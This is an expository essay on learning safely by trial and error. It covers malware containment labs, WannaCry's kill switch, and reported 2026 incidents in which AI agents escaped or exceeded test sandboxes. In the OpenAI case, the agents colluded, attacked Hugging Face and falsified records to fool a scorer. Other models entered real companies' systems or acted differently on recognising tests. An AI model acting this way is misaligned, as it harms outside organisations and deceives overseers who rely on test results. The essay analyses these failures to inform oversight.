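Criminals replaced students as the main writers of such programs. Analysts now run malicious software, or malware, to find out what it does. Much of it waits for instructions sent over the Internet from its owner's computers, so it may do nothing if analysts cut it off from every network. Connecting it, however, may let it send spam or attack other people's computers.

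Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that this dependence also makes tests hard to repeat, because the same sample can behave differently the next day if something has changed on a computer the analyst doesn't control.

Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe in *GQ* a laboratory network they had run for six years to deal with this dilemma. They begin by blocking all of a program's contact with the outside and sending its messages to a dummy server, which accepts everything but gives no meaningful replies. Once they understand a type of message and believe it is safe, they let through only that type, defined as narrowly as possible. Then they run the program again and see what else it tries. This applies the iterative method to containment, and they found it one of the best ways to learn what a program does.

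In early 2006, Kreibich and colleagues caught 66 different worms. The fastest took about four seconds to infect the next machine, but the slowest took more than seven minutes, and a three-minute test would probably have missed about ten of them. In 2008 they studied Storm, a large network of hijacked computers. Published articles often said that one class of these computers was harmless and only passed messages along, but the containment system caught Storm's operators trying to use them to plant malicious code on websites. If the researchers had relied on the articles and set looser rules, the attacks would have gone through.

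Even a very small exception could cause trouble. In 2009, one family of spam programs became inactive when the dummy mail server did not reply as a real one would, so the team allowed a single harmless test email through to Google. Google recognised the program from its opening greeting, and the laboratory's addresses were blacklisted. The team then stopped allowing test messages and made the dummy server more convincing.

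Another group, which ran a similar system called Botlab, decided that it could not solve the problem and stopped analysing new samples, because even a harmless-looking message to a criminal network might cause other infected computers to do damage. Kreibich and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that a contained sample may not work properly, but say that tight containment can guarantee that it harms nobody else, as long as they can still tell its attacks from its requests for instructions. The guarantee also depends on their assumption that the sample cannot break out of the simulated computer it runs on. They had no automatic way to check that their containment rules worked as intended.

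Most published papers gave readers even less information about containment. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) examined 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. Containment was relevant to 28 of them. Only 21% of those 28 clearly used it, and 71% did not mention it. At the leading conferences, 64% did not mention it. The survey gives the share of papers that did not describe their containment rules as 75% in one place and 77% in another. Two of the people who built GQ also worked on the survey, so they had reason to care about the omission. Some researchers may have contained their samples without saying so, but a reader of most of these papers could not tell whether the experiment had been safe.

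The survey found gaps in realism too. Three-quarters of the 36 papers let the malware reach the Internet in some form, and about a third did not say how long they had let it run. Some samples are useless because somebody has already shut down or taken over the computers that controlled them, and without orders they may look harmless in a test. None of the 16 papers for which this mattered discussed removing such samples.

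### What a quiet test shows

Some malware checks for signs that it is running in an analyst's laboratory, and stops or behaves differently if it finds them. A test in which a program does nothing harmful is therefore weaker evidence that the program is safe, and repeating the test may not help.

Suppose one in ten programs sent to a laboratory is harmful. Harmless programs are always quiet, and a harmful one stays quiet with probability $q$. After one quiet test, the chance that a program is harmful is

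$$\frac{0.1q}{0.1q + 0.9}$$

If $q$ is 5%, a quiet test lowers the chance from 10% to about 0.6%. If $q$ is 50%, the chance is still 5.3%.

How far ten quiet tests lower the chance that a program is harmful depends on why harmful programs stay quiet. If each harmful program has an independent 50% chance of revealing itself in every test, the chance falls to about one in 9,000. But if half of the harmful programs always detect the laboratory and the other half never do, the first test catches all the programs that testing can catch, and the chance stays at 5.3% through the next nine. The $3/n$ rule for failure-free testing has the same limitation, because it assumes that a system fails as often in the test as in use.

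If the program attacks something during a test, the analyst still learns that it is harmful. Analysts can also make the laboratory more realistic, but Kreibich and colleagues expected this to turn into an arms race. Another option is to read the program's code as well as run it. Kreibich and colleagues worked out what Storm's error reports meant by going back and forth between the two methods, because neither was enough by itself.

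Reading code also has limits. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus". Either answer would then be wrong. A checker could still be useful if it rejected every program that it could not show to be harmless, though it would also reject some harmless ones.

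### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. Hackaday (2017) reported that it had shut down hospital computer systems across the United Kingdom, forcing hospitals to cancel major operations. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how a security researcher noticed that the worm kept trying to contact a web address that nobody owned, so he registered it. He did this routinely and had registered several thousand such addresses to study malware, according to Healthcare Innovation's *How One Cybersecurity Expert Worked Out a “Kill Switch”*. But this worm was written to shut down if the address answered, so its spread largely stopped.

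Accounts differ on why the worm contained this check. HotHardware's *Security Researcher Temporarily Stops WannaCry Global Ransomware Attack Dead In Its Tracks* describes it as an off switch that the worm's author included in case he wanted to stop the attack. Hackaday thought it was meant to detect an analyst's test environment, so that the worm would stay inactive there. If so, registering the address made the check give the same result nearly everywhere as it would in a test environment, and the worm stayed inactive.

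One registration worked for every copy of WannaCry that could reach the address, but owners had to clean up each computer separately. The registration did not unlock files the worm had already encrypted. It also did not fix the flaw that let the worm in, so owners still had to install a patch. Many had old machines, and Microsoft took the unusual step of issuing a patch for Windows XP and other systems it no longer supported.

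New versions also kept appearing. On 14 May, Suiche (2017) reported two. He blocked one by registering its new address. The other spread but could not encrypt anything because one of its files was damaged. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) described another version, whose address was receiving about one connection a second when the company registered it. Registering an address could stop a version only if its writers had left the check in.

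### How software differs from pathogens

A SARS patient took days to infect the next person, but Morris's worm reached thousands of computers overnight. A fast worm can also make many attempts to spread, so it is less likely to die out by luck. The outbreak formula for pathogens gives a program that infects ten others on average only a one in ten chance of dying out after a single escape. Isolating the sick and tracing their contacts took about a month in Beijing, which is far too slow for software. The corrections that worked fast enough, such as the stop message at PARC and the web address in WannaCry, reached many copies at once.

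Software is easier to repair than a patient, though. People can switch off an infected computer, erase it and restore it from a backup. When thousands of machines share a flaw, one patch can fix them all. The patch can travel as fast as the worm, but somebody still has to write and install it. GAO found that more than a month after the Morris worm, several manufacturers had reportedly not supplied patches for the flaws it had used. One large manufacturer said a single repair could require about a dozen versions for its different machines. People had reported one of the flaws to Berkeley well before the worm, but a later release of the software still had it.

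The greatest difference is that malware has an author, who may be working against the analyst. Insects became resistant to DDT without anyone planning it, but a malware author can read about a successful defence and release a new version within days. Analysts may learn little about the new version from results for the old one. Kreibich and colleagues found that samples with the same family name often behaved differently, and one sample behaved like two different families at different times. Still, the malware in these cases could only follow instructions that people had written or sent to it, whereas some of the AI agents that reached outside systems during tests in 2026 worked out for themselves how to do so.

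## AI tests that reached outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, with each copy using a computer to work on a task by itself over many steps. In each of the test's 898 tasks, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do.

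OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, without the internet, and had not asked them to attack any real company. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their makers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands inside Hugging Face's systems, saw a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private collections of code.

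### How long it took to notice

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent that could not find a file during training left a note asking other agents for it. By late May an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed a piece of shared software. OpenAI took the software offline and closed the gaps it had found, which also happened to erase the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were in contact again and had found another way to reach the internet.

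The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on the 13th and announced the break-in on the 16th. On the 17th, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on the 21st.

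The correction time depends on the starting point. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems in about two days. OpenAI began containing the agents twelve days after the renewed internet access on 8 July and almost ten weeks after the first message. It shut down the last of the related models on 29 July.

The failure also grew by itself, but whereas a worm makes new copies of itself, these agents recruited others that OpenAI had already started and could switch off. The main message board had 53 contributors within three hours of opening. By the afternoon of 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board had joined the attack. Luck may also have helped limit the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not find out why.

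### What the agents were after

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the flaw the agent has to use does not actually let anyone reach the flag. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

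The agents also had far more time to work than OpenAI's customers can buy, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier.

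An agent that steals an answer spoils one score, but these agents were also trying to falsify the evidence of what they had done, which matters to anyone who relies on test results. At least 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsified entries. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, and said so openly in their reasoning. Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because it might help the group, while a few refused.

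METR's evidence has limits, most of which METR acknowledges. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. They could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. Because the records were so long, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read much of them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The missed warnings were outside the agreed scope, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened with them. OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

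OpenAI's changes address most of these causes. The company is separating its test computers more strictly from the internet and from each other, and training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or tests. After one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In late August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

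### The other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest of these runs was in April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

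Irregular, a security firm, operated the tests in all six runs. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 10 of 122 runs of its own test, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

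| Tests | Faults in the set-up | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Impossible tasks; unknown flaws in shared software; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Got past the barriers and attacked another company, often after noting that this was out of bounds |
| Irregular, with Claude, from April | Internet left open by mistake, while the instructions said there was none | Entered three organisations; one model stopped on realising that its target was real |
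| Irregular, with Google's Gemini, May | Internet left open by mistake; a fictional company had a real one's name | Entered three companies, and stopped on realising that they were real |
| AISI, July | Internet open on purpose; some tasks wrongly described; no live monitoring | Used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project |

Of these, only OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, and none tried to cross the barrier between the test and AISI's other systems. The news site ComplexDiscovery rightly warns against confusing such behaviour with a breakout. But AISI's incident still counts as an escaping failure, in the sense used for viruses and worms, because nothing limited in advance how far the harm could go. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. By then a volunteer had refused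 the harmful code, and AISI admits that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any reliable technical barrier, made the difference between success and failure.

Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude had some reason to believe that the real companies were part of the test. However, three Claude models received the same false statement and responded differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was in a real company's systems and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

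A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic no longer thought operational faults were the whole explanation. It named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It said it had described both in earlier system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Three uncontrolled cases are too few to show that newer models behave better, as Anthropic cautions.

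The rates are also hard to interpret. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of the six. At AISI, the rate was one run in twelve. The two organisations counted slightly different things, but a nearly 2,000-fold difference suggests that such rates depend at least as much on the test as on the model.

### Isolation and realism

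Properly sealed tests would have prevented many of these incidents, and both Anthropic and AISI now treat internet access as an exception that testers have to justify. But sealing a test makes it less accurate. A human attacker downloads tools and looks things up, so an agent without internet access may fail at a task it could do in the real world, and its developer may then release it with too few safeguards. Researchers who ran malware in closed laboratories had the same difficulty.

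AI complicates testing because the agent also forms a view about whether its surroundings are real. Testers try to make fictional companies convincing, so the agent can learn little from a company seeming real. Early in one run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong if it were on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and published the package. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

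Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the isolation fails, whereas the claim about access would become false and mislead the model. Such instructions may also change the behaviour testers are trying to measure. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

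This gap between testing and use is unusual because the model behaved worse in the test than it probably would with customers. That is somewhat reassuring for customers, but less so for outsiders like Hugging Face, because the agents can harm them before a model is released.

### Models that recognise a test

Mythos 5 was mistaken, but a model can also correctly recognise a test and behave better because of it. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model recognised many of its alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well once it had. In one set of automated tests, the model said it was being tested in about 13% of conversations. This is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

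Suppose a model would misbehave in a share $b$ of real tasks, recognises a test with probability $r$, and always behaves well when it does. It then misbehaves in a share $b(1-r)$ of tests. By the $3/n$ rule, $n$ tests without a failure put an upper bound of about $3/n$ on that share, so

$$b \le \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

After 10,000 clean tests, the bound on misbehaviour in real use is:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound in real use |
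|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 3% |
| All | No bound |

Testers know $n$ exactly but can only roughly estimate $r$. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. If the tests most likely to elicit misbehaviour also look the most contrived, 10,000 clean results are even weaker evidence of safety.

A safety argument based on good behaviour in tests needs evidence that the model could not tell the tests from real use. The 2026 incidents show that it also needs evidence that the model will not mistake real use for a test, and that the test record is accurate. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, even with full records of what they did.

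Monitoring partly avoids this problem because it does not require the model to behave well. OpenAI ran its current monitors over the July records and found that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors after the incident to catch the kinds of behaviour involved, so it is much less certain how well they would catch an unfamiliar failure. They would also be less useful against a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

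### AI Safety Levels

In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 covers systems that pose no serious risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give little help beyond what a search engine would. Level 3 covers models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. Each level requires protections against theft and misuse. Most companies' safety policies also compare test results with thresholds for dangerous abilities, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes.

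A microbiologist who orders a tuberculosis sample knows which biosafety level it needs before it arrives, because doctors have studied the disease for over a century, but an AI developer has to run a new model to find out what it can do. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, so its size was little help in predicting the attack. Gain-of-function research is a closer comparison, because scientists there also have to choose their precautions before they know what they have made. Unlike a microbe, however, an AI model can look for gaps in its containment.

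Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. The Russian laboratory applied the same caution in its rule that every unmeasured system counts as critical. This is probably the best way to use such a scale, but someone must have worked out the next level's protections in time.

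Borrowing from biosafety also left a gap. Biosafety levels apply first to the laboratory, but AI companies had put many of their safeguards on the released product and tested new models without them. Protection was therefore weakest when the developer knew least about the model. Anthropic says that its large security effort in spring 2026 did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

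The levels have since become less central. A new version of Anthropic's policy in early 2026 put more weight on regular risk reports, and the company did not mention the levels in either of its two statements on the incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. The company also said that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

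### A survivable warning, or a failure of containment

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and there is a good case for calling it that. The agents did limited damage, people stopped them, and OpenAI published what went wrong. The iterative method also worked across companies. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find failures that had gone unnoticed since April, and Anthropic then changed its rules for every outside tester who uses its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

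Anthropic reproduced part of the failure in simulation. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that reward cheating, then put it in simulations where another AI model invented the results of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated test and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Like the water tank at Farnborough, the experiment let people study a dangerous failure without repeating the damage. It supports the view that rewarding cheating in training can cause this behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think this is the only cause.

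The incident also supports a less reassuring reading. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and again in early July, and the repairs it made after the last of these held for about a day. It had tested the barrier around the agents, but they got through using flaws that nobody knew about. After that, the outcome depended partly on Hugging Face's defences and on a mass stoppage that METR could not explain. The agents were also pursuing little more than a passing score and were not trying to prevent shutdown, so OpenAI's ability to shut them down is weak evidence that it could shut down agents that resisted.

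Both readings fit the facts, but they support different conclusions: that people can learn a great deal from a failure like this one, and that a developer can no longer assume the barrier will hold when planning a test. AISI has drawn the second conclusion for its own tests, and now wants to limit in advance what a model could do if it went beyond its task. OpenAI's new controls have the same purpose. METR did not assess them because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs.

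## Which differences decide whether trial and error works

Whether trial and error works depends on more than whether failures stay inside the test. De Havilland drew a false conclusion from its fatigue test of the Comet cabin, even though the test stayed completely contained. OpenAI learned a good deal from a test that its agents broke out of. The table below gives answers to the seven questions from the opening section for the main cases, and its last column shows how trial and error turned out. Several entries are judgment calls, especially in that column.

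| Case | Cost of one failure | Grows by itself? | Stopped in time? | Can people undo it? | Test like use? | Theory predicts the danger? | Reacts to testing? | Did trial and error work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A380 wing | One test wing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Timber tower | One test building | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, in detailed models | No | Yes |
| Comet cabin | A cabin section in the test, 56 lives in service | No | Not in service | Not the deaths | No | No | No | Only after two crashes |
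| 737 MAX | 189 lives, then 157 | No | No | Not the deaths | No | Poorly | No | Only after two crashes |
| Nimrod | 14 lives | No | No | Not the deaths | No | Yes, with competent analysis | No | No |
| Insecticides | Bees, soil, wildlife | No, but it builds up | Over decades | Partly | No | No | Insects do | Mostly |
| Remote critical experiments | One assembly | Yes | Yes, by heat | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
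| Chernobyl test | A reactor and the land around it | Yes | No | No | No | The design documents had it wrong | No | No |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Everyone | Yes, if it started | No | No | No safe test | Yes | No | Nobody could try it |
| Castle Bravo fallout | Hundreds of people's health and homes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes, at the islanders' expense |
| SARS in laboratories | One infection, or an epidemic | Yes | Yes, in about a month | Not the deaths | Not a safety test | Partly | No | Partly |
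| Gene splicing | Unknown at first | Possibly | Never needed | Probably | Yes, in mice | Partly | No | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly much of life on Earth | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Only for parts | Partly | No | Nobody has tried |
| Xerox worm | About 100 crashed computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Morris worm | Thousands of slowed computers | Yes | In about two days | Mostly | No | Yes, but Morris misjudged it | No | Partly |
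| Malware laboratories | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Often | Partly |
| AI tests in 2026 | Break-ins at several organisations | Partly | Late | Mostly | No | No | Yes | Partly |

These technologies have little in common, but comparing them can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and argues that learning why a policy would not carry over to AI is also informative.

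### Where containment sorts the cases wrongly

The remote-controlled experiments at Los Alamos and the tests of the A380 wing and the timber tower were all contained, and engineers learned what they needed from them. De Havilland's fatigue test and Boeing's 2012 simulator trial were also contained, but two fatal crashes followed each. The Xerox worm escaped, and farmers deliberately spread insecticides across whole countries, yet people still corrected most of what went wrong.

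The Comet is a hard case because its test did well on every question about harm but did not closely resemble service conditions. De Havilland had no theory good enough to reveal the difference.

The critical experiments are hard to classify for a different reason. A chain reaction can grow far faster than any virus or worm, which counts against trial and error, but heat, distance and readings taken below criticality compensated for that speed.

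Containment limits the harm a failure does, but it does not ensure that the result applies to whatever people build next. Even a perfectly contained test may settle very little. Morone and Woodhouse consider deliberately melting down a large reactor somewhere very remote. A meltdown can take many courses and a test would follow only one, so even several meltdowns would probably be inconclusive. In July 1985, researchers in Idaho answered a much narrower question when they cut off the coolant to a small reactor to see which fission products would come out.

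### When errors are cheap enough to learn from

In 2021 Paul Christiano worked out a condition under which people can afford to learn from an AI system's mistakes while it is in use. He called such a situation "low-stakes". Suppose a system makes $T$ decisions in a row while its trainers keep correcting it. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of how everything turns out if the system makes choice $y$ at step $t$ and an ideal system makes every decision after that. Two more quantities describe the risk:

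- $\rho$ is the largest difference that any single choice can make to $U_t$.
- $k$ is the delay, in decisions, before the trainers can act on what they learned from a decision.

Because an ideal system takes over immediately afterwards, $\rho$ covers only the harm that perfect later decisions could not repair. If a clerk can recover a mistaken refund the next day, almost none of the harm counts. If a virus escapes, the harm that counts is whatever would remain after the best possible response. So $\rho$ combines the size of a failure, its growth and whether people can undo it. The correction time, counted in decisions, is $k$.

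Take the simplest case, with $k = 1$, and write $y_t$ for the system's choice and $y_t^*$ for the ideal one. The total loss compared with an ideal system is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big]$$

Each term is the value lost through one decision. Adding the terms doesn't count any loss twice, because the value left after one decision, assuming ideal choices from then on, equals the value available at the start of the next.

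Without any learning, every term could be as large as $\rho$ and the total could reach $\rho T$. With learning, the total depends on how strongly the trainers adjust the system after each error. Large adjustments remove faults quickly but overreact to the peculiarities of recent cases, while small ones leave faults in place for longer. If $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment, standard results put these two costs at about $a/\eta$ and $b\eta T$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Their sum is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{a/(bT)}$, which gives $2\sqrt{abT}$. The loss then grows with the square root of the number of decisions. Allowing for the size of errors and the delay, Christiano's target is

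$$\text{total loss} \le C\,\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

for some constant $C$. The average loss per decision is at most $C\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks towards zero as the system keeps working.

Suppose $C = 1$ and a company's AI system settles a million insurance claims. Each claim is worth $50 to the company, so $50 million is at stake.

| Situation | $\rho$ | $k$ | $\rho k$ | Limit on total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
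| Small payments, quick correction | $20 | 100 | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Small payments, slow correction | $20 | 10,000 | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Access to all the company's money | $50 million | 1 | $50 million | $50 billion |

With small payments and quick correction, the company can lose at most 4% of what is at stake. If it goes on to settle 100 million claims, the limit falls to 0.4%.

With slow correction, the $200 million limit is useless, because a million errors of $20 each can't cost more than $20 million. The formula gives a lower limit than this simple count only when $T$ is larger than $k^2$, which here means more than 100 million claims. If correction is a hundred times slower, the company needs ten thousand times as many claims before the formula becomes useful.

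When the system can spend all the company's money, the limit is a thousand times what the company owns. The formula still holds, but a single bad decision can ruin the company before anyone corrects it, leaving no later decisions to improve. So the condition is reassuring only when $\rho k$, the most that people can lose before the next correction, is small compared with everything at stake.

The square root also depends on assumptions about learning. The trainers need a correct measure of loss, and Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the true one, since the best choice may depend on facts that emerge only years later. They would have to settle for choices that look best on the information available. The learning must also converge. Mathematicians can prove this for "convex" losses, where every step downhill leads towards the same lowest point, but the neural networks behind modern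 AI do not have convex losses. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway, because whatever stops training from finding a better system also limits the ideal system it can fairly be compared with. The experiments he knew of were consistent with this. This argument for the bound is plausible but much weaker than the proof for the convex case.

### Failures that the formula leaves out

Christiano himself warned that low stakes do not guarantee safety. Even if every large change took thousands of small steps, AI could still make things much worse if people did not understand those steps. A failure that nobody notices can go uncorrected indefinitely, however often the trainers update the system.

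In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe how this could happen in AI training. They examine seven techniques for giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, and seven general conditions that could defeat those techniques. In one technique, training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't check a claim, they can't reward it for being true, so training continues but no longer corrects false claims of that kind.

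A gap between test and use does little harm while the stakes are low, because the trainers learn from the decisions the system faces in use. The system's performance drops when conditions change, then recovers. If $\rho k$ is large, the trainers have to find the failures in a safer setting before the system goes into use, and their success depends on how closely that setting resembles real use. Dung and Mai include this gap among their seven conditions, since a system may learn to behave well in training and behave differently outside it. They think the gap could cause every technique they examined to fail except one, a proposed "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

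Trial and error is also harder when the system adapts to the test. An ordinary fault strikes more or less at random, so it usually shows up first in decisions that don't matter much. But suppose only one decision in a million could cause a disaster, and the system can recognise that decision and behaves well in all the others. Trainers who review a thousand of those million decisions at random have a one in a thousand chance of seeing it, and good behaviour in the others is almost no evidence of how the system will behave in that one.

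Engineers often respond to such uncertainty by adding barriers. If ten barriers each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. Dung and Mai point out that if all ten always fail at the same time, they still fail together 10% of the time. Even if they only sometimes share a cause of failure, the risk can be much higher than if they were independent. For example, if a condition that disables all ten arises one time in a hundred, they fail together at least that often, which is 100 million times as often as independent barriers would.

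The overlap between alignment techniques looks substantial. Three of the seven fit easily into the way companies already train models: feedback from people, feedback from another AI, and "weak-to-strong" training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. On Dung and Mai's account, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities become too great, or jump too suddenly, for its supervisor.
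- The model starts deceiving its trainers early in training.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Combining techniques with different weaknesses should help more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's deception, but they might collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal signals directly, so collusion doesn't matter, but it might fail on a model that learned deception early. Only one of the five conditions above, the failure of good behaviour to carry over, threatens both techniques.

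A less reliable second barrier can add more safety than a more reliable one if it fails independently of the first. Suppose the first barrier fails 10% of the time. If the second fails 5% of the time, but only when the first has also failed, both fail together 5% of the time. If the second instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, both fail together 2% of the time.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is based on reasoning about the techniques rather than on measurements, and they knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system. Two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions, so their list shows where to look for joint failures but not how common such failures are.

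### Tests that would be safe but impossibly large

Some questions have factual answers that no practical experiment could find. Weinberg (1972) called them "trans-scientific" in *Science and trans-science*. One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations in mice. At high doses, about 30 roentgens doubles the natural mutation rate. American standards then accepted a yearly dose of roughly 150 millirem for the public. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirem would raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. Detecting this increase directly, at 95% confidence, would take about eight billion mice.

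The number is so large because of chance variation. If researchers expect $N$ mutations, the count will typically vary by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one experiment to the next. To detect an increase of a fraction $\varepsilon$, they need

$$\varepsilon N > \sqrt{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N > \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of mice needed. Raising the dose thirtyfold would cut that number about 900-fold, which is consistent with Weinberg's figure of about ten million for the higher dose.

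He made the same point about reactors. Directly checking an estimate of one catastrophic accident per ten million reactor-years would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Scientists can calculate what happens if every safety rod fails just as the turbine shuts down, but whether all the rods could fail together is a trans-scientific question. Size also limits testing. A manufacturer can build a jet engine and run it until problems appear, but nobody builds a second Aswan Dam to see how it ages over a century.

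In a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, a reader of the journal Minerva objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters because theory can move a question from one group to the other. Indirect experiments suggested that the effect of X-rays at low doses might be proportional to the square of the dose. In that case, 150 millirem would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025%, two hundred times less than if the effect were proportional to the dose itself. Weinberg thought those experiments were suggestive but not conclusive, because they too relied on extrapolation from high doses.

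Better engineering can also make the question less important. By 1972, manufacturers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed. This brought the dose much closer to zero, where everyone agreed there was no danger, so the remaining uncertainty about low doses mattered much less.

### Failures that combine faster than people can understand them

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He classified systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads quickly and leaves people little time or room to intervene. He thought systems with both properties, such as nuclear power plants, were prone to these accidents.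 A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so neither is prone to them.

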